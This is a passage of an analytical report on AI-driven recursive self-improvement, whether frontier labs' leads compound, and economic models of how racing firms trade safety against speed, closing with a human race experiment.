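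How much the leader's advantage would grow depends on how much a better model speeds up work on the next one, and on what else that work needs.

### A simple equation

Suppose a laboratory's progress follows

g = k × L^a × E^(1−a) / A

A is the efficiency of the laboratory's methods and g is its yearly growth rate. L is research labour, E is experiment compute and k is a constant. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with experiments. Dividing by A represents ideas getting harder to find as methods improve.

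Labour comes from people and from AI:

L = people + c × (chips running AI researchers) × A²

A, the quality of a laboratory's methods, is squared on the assumption that better methods both let the laboratory run more copies of its model on the same chips and make each copy more capable. A start-up with brilliant staff can compete while people do nearly all the research. Once AI does nearly all of it, a laboratory needs chips to run its AI researchers as well as its experiments.

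With a fixed number of chips, g is then proportional to A^(2a−1). If a is above one half, each improvement speeds up the next, and if a is below one half, progress slows.

The table compares two laboratories that have the same number of chips and use AI for all their research. The leader's methods start out 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's, and the follower's efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

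| Years | Leader, a = 0.6 | Follower, a = 0.6 | Leader's advantage | Leader, a = 0.4 | Follower, a = 0.4 | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5× | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5× |
| 1 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 1.7× | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.4× |
| 2 | 38 | 18 | 2.1× | 8.2 | 6.2 | 1.3× |
| 3 | 800 | 220 | 3.7× | 16 | 13 | 1.3× |

When a is 0.6, the leader's advantage more than doubles in three years. When a is 0.4, the advantage shrinks because experiments matter more and the follower has just as many chips for those. Steeper diminishing returns would also shrink the advantage. With a at 0.6, dividing by A^1.4 instead of A gives exactly the same figures as setting a to 0.4.

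In both cases the follower takes the same path as the leader and stays between four and five months behind. With strong feedback, that lag represents more and more progress.

The lead in months grows if the leader also has more chips. If it had twice as many as the follower for both AI researchers and experiments, it would be 16 or 17 months ahead after one year, whichever value a has. So in this model, at least at first, an advantage in chips matters more than the strength of the feedback. The model leaves out copying, which would help the follower. With a at 0.6, it also breaks down after a little over four years, when the leader's efficiency would become infinite.

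### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with many AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the extra researchers end up waiting for experiments to run. The equation above assumes that σ is exactly 1.

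Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If the two are good substitutes, the firms should have used much more compute per employee, and they did. For each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, which gives a σ of 2.58.

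But as frontier models grow, larger experiments are needed to show whether a method will work in them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted the near-frontier experiments a firm could afford instead of its raw compute. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages. This version estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the firm also runs more experiments.

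The two results lead to different forecasts. With σ above 1, AI researchers could set off explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. With σ below 1, that could happen only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data are too limited to settle the matter. They had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests that a third is much too low. The assumption weakens the second result most. If research compute is always a fixed fraction of training compute, then once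 the regression controls for training compute, only headcount can respond to prices, so the near-zero σ may be very weak evidence about experiments.

If the second version is right anyway, research compute matters only relative to training compute. A firm with a tenth of the leader's chips that splits them between research and training in the same proportion could then run just as many experiments at the scale of its own models. With similar staff, it could improve its methods as fast as the leader. It would still have a tenth of the compute to use them with, and its methods might not work in the leader's larger models.

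People who study the laboratories have the same disagreement, but they put it in terms of how much faster labour must be to double overall progress. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said that doubling progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that labour about five times as fast would be enough. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight. In the equation above, labour that is s times as fast doubles progress when s^a = 2, so each estimate implies a value of a.

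| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Implied a |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40× | 0.19 |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8× | 0.33 |
| Redwood Research | about 5× | 0.43 |

All three values are below one half, so in the example the follower would keep pace. However, that threshold depends on how fast AI labour improves. If AI labour grew with the cube of A instead of the square, a lead would widen for any value of a above one third. The AI Futures Project's figure is at that lower threshold, and Redwood Research's is above it.

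Tasks that AI cannot do could be a bottleneck, as could a shortage of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments aside and divides research into many tasks, all of which matter and some of which only humans can do. More efficient methods let a laboratory run more copies of its model, but the extra copies cannot do the human-only tasks. A more capable model leaves fewer of those tasks. A leader with the best model could therefore have an advantage that a rival could not match by buying chips.

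### How strong is the feedback so far?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a better model would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. At past rates, gaining one point on the index takes methods that are about 15 percent more efficient. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more effort. Each point would therefore have to make research at least 15 percent more productive to offset the extra effort needed for the next one.

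Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If staff became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise roughly 12-fold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

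They describe two reasons why an acceleration might fade. First, some methods have a natural ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, research can at most double its speed. Second, AI may improve fastest at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while progress on designing new kinds of model stays slow. In either case, a leader could pull ahead for a while and then stall, which would give followers time to copy what it had found.

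Money creates a separate feedback loop. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train the next model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues say this is already happening at individual firms. The loop could widen a lead even if AI never did any research.

#### Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rapid increase is more informative than the exact percentage.

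Claude's judgement also seems to have improved. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the model matched or beat the human 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The gain is sizeable for a skill that should be hard to automate, though choosing the next step is easier than choosing what to research.

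METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October to measure the overall effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

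Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. The company was also more cautious in public than in private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report it said it was plausible that AI had already more than doubled that speed.

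#### Google

Google's account has changed several times. In September, when its flagship model was months late, Google cited its rapid releases of smaller Flash models as a sign of progress in recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its own successors), according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The October report found no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor.

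These statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to a model without making the company's progress faster than its earlier trend. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on a comparison with a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview. If the October finding is right, AI sped up Anthropic's progress much more than Google's over the same months.

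#### Forecasts

This year's evidence has led forecasters to predict much earlier dates for AI milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the dates only slightly.

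In November the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* made a much larger change. All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast is therefore not independent support for measurements like METR's, and it would change again if those measurements turned out to be wrong.

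If the group is right, people will soon contribute very little to AI research, and neolabs founded on their researchers' judgement have perhaps a year to turn it into another advantage. Other forecasters were far more doubtful when METR asked them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8 percent.

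### Google's recovery

If AI that does research made leads compound quickly, a large developer that fell behind in 2026 should have had great trouble catching up. Google is a useful test because well-informed observers had already dismissed it as a contender.

Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an August 7 article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had zero chance of having the best model again. Google had just replaced DeepMind's leadership, lost many of its reinforcement learning researchers and dropped its planned flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its best model ranked eighth or ninth. Google had also agreed to sell Anthropic more than 20 percent of the AI chips it ships through the end of 2027. Kan and colleagues thought Google lacked the conviction to pursue recursive self-improvement, and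 expected both Meta and Elon Musk's AI company to overtake it by the end of the year.

Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), another negative report from the summer, linked the company's trouble partly to low morale among staff who objected to its military contracts. Google denied that morale was hurting its models and said that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier.

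Less than twelve weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index, although only selected users could try it. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither Meta nor Musk's company had overtaken Google.

Google's return to the front rank is good evidence that leads were not compounding fast enough in 2026 to shut out a rival with plenty of chips. If METR is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its old pace. Google returned despite this, at a time when it could find no acceleration in its own research.

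But Google is a very unusual follower. It owns more AI compute than any other firm and was willing to give up cloud revenue so that DeepMind could use more of it. In the research equation, a follower with more chips than the leader can overtake it even if the leader has a better model. A start-up or Chinese laboratory as far behind as Google was in August could not have done the same. Google's recovery was also less sudden than it looked, because it was already promoting Gemini 4 when SemiAnalysis dismissed Google.

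Public rankings may also understate the gap. They compare models that firms have released or shown to testers, and Anthropic may have been using a better model internally. Index scores also come largely from tasks with clear answers, so two models that score about the same could differ in how much they help with research.

### What happens when leaders keep their best models?

A leader that sells access to its best model lets rivals use it for their own research. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's public models might speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal ones do, in which case some firms outside Anthropic could gain more from AI than OpenAI does. It also raises the possibility that most of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models as part of a deal over compute, which would mean that Anthropic has helped a rival catch up.

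If the leader kept its best model internal, followers would lose this help. Suppose the internal model makes the leader's research labour four times as productive, while the best model that followers can rent or download only doubles theirs. With the same staff and chips, the leader would progress 32 percent faster than a follower if a is 0.4 and 52 percent faster if a is 0.6. Followers would also be unable to distil the leader's best model.

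Start-ups would probably suffer most. Google and OpenAI can automate research with their own internal models, but a start-up has to use models it can rent or download until it has trained something better. Its researchers' ideas would have to make up for weaker AI labour as well as fewer chips.

To gain this advantage, the leader would give up sales, which fund its chips. In the example, withholding the model would no longer help the leader if it lost more than about a quarter of its research chips when a is 0.4, or a third when a is 0.6. At first, it might have more research chips, because it could use those that would have served customers. But customers could leave quickly if a competitor released a better model than the one the leader was still selling.

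A leader can avoid most of that cost for a few months by selling its previous model while it uses the new one for research. How long it can wait depends on how close its rivals are. When several firms are a few months apart, as in late 2026, each has a strong reason to release its new model. A firm a year ahead could keep its newest model to itself and still sell the best one on the market, so withholding costs least when the lead is already large.

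## Do race models say that fewer firms would be safer?

In most formal models of AI races, having fewer firms makes the race safer if nothing else changes. The usual argument is that a firm with a long lead can hold back its best AI model for months and could use that time to make it safer, while a firm whose rivals are weeks behind has less time to do so. But greater dependence on new algorithms would also change how well firms can see each other's progress and how much they gain by being first, and those changes can matter more than the number of firms.

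All of these models involve what *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls a tradeoff between safety and performance. A developer can put resources into performance, which improves its chance of winning, or into safety, which makes disaster less likely. Unlike in the classical patent races, one firm's recklessness can cause a disaster that costs every firm its profits.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can improve their chances of winning by skimping on precautions. In the model, disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, or when there is more enmity between them, meaning that each team minds more if another wins.

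A small example shows why. Suppose each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 otherwise.

If the teams know each other's skill and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the second, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 and still be sure of winning. If it chose 0.4, the runner-up could win by dropping nearly all its own precautions. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two, so the leader has to choose a lower safety level to stay ahead.

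If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, each has to choose its safety level based on averages. With two teams, each has an even chance of winning, and every extra 0.1 of safety lowers a team's chance by about 10 percentage points. Both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5.

| Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows the skill levels | Average disaster risk if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
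| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in both columns, but it is also higher in the second, where teams know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* presents this effect of knowledge as surprising. In the example, teams that learn they are close drop almost all their precautions, and close races are more common than lopsided ones.

The danger is smaller if skill matters more than risk-taking. If skill varied twice as widely, two uninformed teams would take full precautions, and the average risk for two informed teams would fall to 42 percent.

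### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

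The model also has a critical market size. Firms in markets smaller than this expect to benefit from achieving AGI, but in larger markets they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to turn out well or to cause a disaster. Winning safely is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 150. A firm that builds AGI then loses 25 on average. If one of two firms withdraws, the other builds AGI anyway, and the firm that withdrew loses 75 on average. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, it loses only 50 on average. Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

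*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. This happens when the winner takes a large prize and later firms get little.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical size, it also makes disaster less likely, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety. Above that size, it makes disaster more likely. Dziuda concludes that a government might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

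A better algorithm is in some ways like extra resources, because it lets a firm do more with the same chips. This model suggests that a new method would reduce risk in a market of two or three firms and increase it in a crowded one, if the method spread to the whole industry and helped safety as much as capability.

### When firms can respond to each other

Those results come from models in which firms choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, which is less than 1, and pacing means advancing only that fast. There is no danger until the more capable firm goes beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, after which both firms face the same risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good.

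A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the risk beyond the safety threshold is a constant rate λ, two comparisons decide what happens:

both firms do better racing than pacing if λ < (1 − g) × (α − β)

racing is the best reply to a rival that always races if λ ≤ (1 − g) × α

Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. When both firms race, each gains from its own progress (α) and loses from its rival's (β), so α − β measures the net benefit. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm compares the danger with the whole of α, because slowing down would give up its own progress without slowing its rival.

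In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

| Disaster rate beyond the safety threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. Faster safety research helps. If g rose to three quarters, both cutoffs would halve, and firms could sustain pacing at lower levels of danger.

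More danger also makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms have more to lose. But at a disaster rate of 0.4, which means about a one-in-three chance of disaster in each unit of time, the firms would still race. Profits in the example grow so quickly that the firms expect to gain from racing despite the risk, and the model leaves out everyone else's losses.

#### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays secret for a fixed time before its release. In the middle range, pacing remains possible only if that time is short enough, because a firm keeps any lead it builds in secret even if its rival then starts racing.

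The greater the danger, the more secrecy there can be without firms abandoning pacing. With the values above and the discount rate of 3 from the same example, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. If the disaster rate is below the lower cutoff, firms don't pace even when the delay is very short. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can keep pacing however long the delay is.

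#### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, but no earlier than a firm whose rival had never started.

As a rough estimate from one set of the model's values, a firm without an active rival would stop after about 1.9 units of time, having run a 44 percent risk of disaster. Two evenly matched firms could go on for 3.5 units and run a 78 percent risk. Removing the rival lowers the risk a lot, but a single firm still accepts a risk that few people outside it would choose.

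If each firm would take too long to learn that the other had stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But learning sooner is not always better if the firms also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. In another example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that might stop.

| Average time to detect that a rival has stopped | What the firms can do |
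|---|---|
| 3 units | Both may stop immediately, or both may race forever |
| 1 unit | Both race forever |
| Half a unit | Each is willing to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow |

In the middle row, detection is fast enough that a firm would rather keep going until it sees its rival stop. Since both firms reason this way, neither stops. A small improvement in transparency could therefore make things worse.

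### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan tries to quantify the effect of competition. His "takeoff" runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive. In his model, three racing laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of compute they use for capability research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

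The gap comes from what each laboratory counts when it considers one more month of delay. It accepts the delay only if doing so reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term contains N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second term is the value of getting ahead, which depends on how strongly arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning (κ) and on the prize's share of the industry's value (π). If all laboratories slow down together, none of them loses ground, so the hurdle under a common rule is r.

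With Gan's values, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month for three racing laboratories and 0.25 percent under a common rule.

| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating them from how laboratories behave. He then chose κ so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how much competition could matter if the scenario is right. When he starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and on average the value of getting ahead explains less than half of the difference.

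The common rule is also extreme, since it would let laboratories spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research. They would still finish because compute doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months a laboratory would have about 2,900 times its starting compute, and 0.06 percent of that is more than all the compute it started with. A rule that could delay the takeoff by at most 12 months would cut the risk only to 47 percent.

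The effect of adding laboratories depends partly on how much danger each one brings. The table covers the case where total danger stays the same if more laboratories work at the same pace, so each contributes a smaller share. If each laboratory instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

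If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories would offset some of the benefit by raising the share of their compute spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race.

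#### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule even if nobody imposed that rule. This is because no laboratory could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would move the whole industry forward, so each would have to take into account all the danger its own work created.

Gan notes that real publication falls short of this. Laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they release.

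Even with full publication, a laboratory with far more chips could get ahead if the shared methods worked better at larger scale, and some of its incentive to race would return. Publication should slow a race most when the firms have similar amounts of compute.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to try

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the decision to release a finished model. Two firms can each release a product now or test it first. If a product proves unsafe after release, its maker pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

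Suppose each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm with the whole market earns 1 in each period from a safe product, or loses 4.5 if the product is unsafe. Releasing now therefore loses 0.1 on average (0.8 − 0.9). If a period of testing would reveal any fault, two cooperating firms would both wait.

Competing firms also want to release first. Suppose there is a 72 percent chance that both products are safe, and that the first firm to release keeps more than half of the market after its rival joins. How tempting it is to release first depends on how much more than half that firm keeps.

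| First firm's later market share | Average gain from being first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.144 | Both release now |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both release or both wait |
| 55% | 0.036 | Both wait |

In the first row, the gain from being first is larger than the expected loss. In the second, neither firm would release alone, but each would release if it expected the other to, because they would then split the market and each would expect to lose only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

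The opposite can happen if tests are poor and the two products are very similar. Each firm can then learn whether its own product is safe by letting its rival go first. One firm or both may hold back, even when the two would earn more in total by releasing together.

This second result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product. It applies well to an unreliable coding assistant, but not to a disaster that nobody can undo, because such a disaster would also harm the firm that waited.

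### Where the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals increases danger, while both of Fudenberg and Koh's models show that it can make restraint possible. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so they can also slow down because a rival has slowed, or speed up if it breaks its word.

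Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to ordinary competition, because AI developers release models every few months and have time to react to each other. The earlier model may fit better if a firm believes that one secret push will decide the race.

The models also differ on whether a firm can make its rivals safer by slowing down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if it is worth less. In his main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others. If one slows all the way to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35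 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction only about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves.

Sharing methods openly looks helpful in Gan's model but could be harmful in Choi and colleagues' model. Firms that share methods will tend to build similar products, which are more likely to be safe or unsafe together. When good tests are available, this gives firms more reason to release early, because a firm with a safe product is more likely to have a rival whose product is also safe. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that publication removes every advantage of being first. In practice, two firms with the same knowledge could still compete to sign up customers, so openness might slow research but still leave firms in a hurry to release.

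### What would a shift to algorithms change?

#### More rivals

If important methods were cheap to invent and spread quickly, more firms could reach the frontier. Having more firms raises the risk in the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan. The other models have only two firms, but *Racing to Ruin* compares two active firms with one, and the comparison also suggests that more firms would raise the risk.

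The result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may not apply directly here, because they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while a new method could attract investors and enlarge the pool. In their model, adding resources to a crowded race would increase the danger.

#### A closer race

The models differ more on how much the closeness of the race matters. In the example based on *Racing to the Precipice*, an informed leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is very dangerous. Closeness matters much less in Gan's model. If one of three laboratories gained a year's lead, its reward for arriving another month earlier would fall by about 16 percent, and its rivals' by about 6 percent.

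*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that, contrary to the usual argument, a larger lead can make a firm less willing to slow down for safety. In the middle range of danger, a leader that is slightly ahead may slow to the pace of safety work and let its rival catch up. A leader that is far ahead has more time for safety work, but it may keep racing because it would give up more profit by losing its lead.

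#### Less visible progress

Rivals can see a new data centre long before it opens, but they can't see a better training method that a laboratory keeps secret. If progress came mainly from such methods, a laboratory could move ahead for longer before anyone noticed.

Hidden methods would make pacing harder in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, except in the middle case where faster detection backfires. They would probably reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because teams would know less about how close they were to each other. The first effect seems more important. Laboratories already learn roughly how close they are whenever a rival releases a model, so hidden methods would do little to keep them from knowing this. Hidden methods would still make it hard to tell whether a rival had kept a promise to slow down.

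#### A larger or smaller prize

If rivals can copy a new method within weeks, a firm gains little by developing it first. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model would then have less reason to release early, and the laboratories in Gan's model would race more slowly. In Gan's model, reducing the winner's prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and raising the prize to three quarters increases the chance to 81 percent.

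A secret method that put its owner far ahead of its competitors would have the opposite effect. Automated AI research might too, if it turned a small lead today into a large one next year.

#### Changing several things at once

The number of rivals and the value of being first would probably change together. A method that everyone can copy lets more firms compete but gives each less to gain from being first, while a secret method may leave only two serious contenders with a great deal at stake. Gan's formula can show how these effects might balance. The table changes the number of laboratories and κ by invented amounts and keeps his other assumptions.

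| | Laboratories | Effect of arriving early (κ) | Hurdle for one more month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 3 | 0.075 | 8.3% |
| Methods spread quickly | 5 | half as strong | 6.9% |
| A secret method decides the race | 2 | twice as strong | 9.5% |

Laboratories race faster when the hurdle is higher, so the five would race more slowly than the original three, and the two would race faster. Different numbers could reverse this order, but the example shows that the number of firms alone does not determine how fast they race. A shift to algorithms could bring in more competitors and still make the race safer if new methods spread quickly enough to make winning less valuable.

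### The costs of having fewer firms

These models compare firms' incentives to be careful and leave out most other effects of concentration. Even on safety, a monopolist can choose badly. In Choi and colleagues' model, it releases its product too early if it pays for too little of the harm. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns, the firm would need to pay for half of any damage to make the right choice. It couldn't do so if half the cost of a catastrophe exceeded everything it owned, so it would still have reason to take risks that are bad for the public.

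Concentration also creates single points of failure. Choi and colleagues cite the international AI safety report, which warns about relying on a few general-purpose models. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all used the same model, a single flaw could disrupt them at once. More suppliers would reduce that danger only if their models failed in different ways, and companies that copied the same method might share the same weakness.

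None of the models includes the political power that a single developer could gain. A firm with the only AI able to do most valuable work could set its own terms with customers and perhaps governments. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge its safety claims, since there would be no comparable model to test and fewer experts working elsewhere. Gan also leaves out customers' gains, so his risk figures don't count medicines or other benefits that a long delay would postpone.

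## What do experiments and firms' conduct show about racing and safety?

Evidence from an experiment and from biology suggests that people cut corners when they compete, as race models assume, though it is less clear that those who fall behind cut more corners. Leading AI companies have also held back models during a close race, but they probably lost little by doing so.

### A race in the laboratory

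In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a technology race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player acted as a company with one competitor, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development.

Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Players also earned a few points in each round, always more for Unsafe than for Safe.

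A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Losers kept their few points and faced no risk of a setback.

The table gives average earnings, calculated from these rules, for players who make the same choice every time. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

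| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.19 | 64.0% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £0.97 | 55.8% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £0.24 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk was 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 14 pence each, about an eighth of what they would have earned by always choosing Safe. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They were tempted to go slightly faster than the other player, because someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would beat an opponent who never did, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

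Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting their data, and neither held up. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played.

The researchers added the 10 percent version later. Players chose Unsafe more often in it, but the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for age, sex, nationality and partners' influence on each other. Nationality could matter because 69 percent of the players in that version came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

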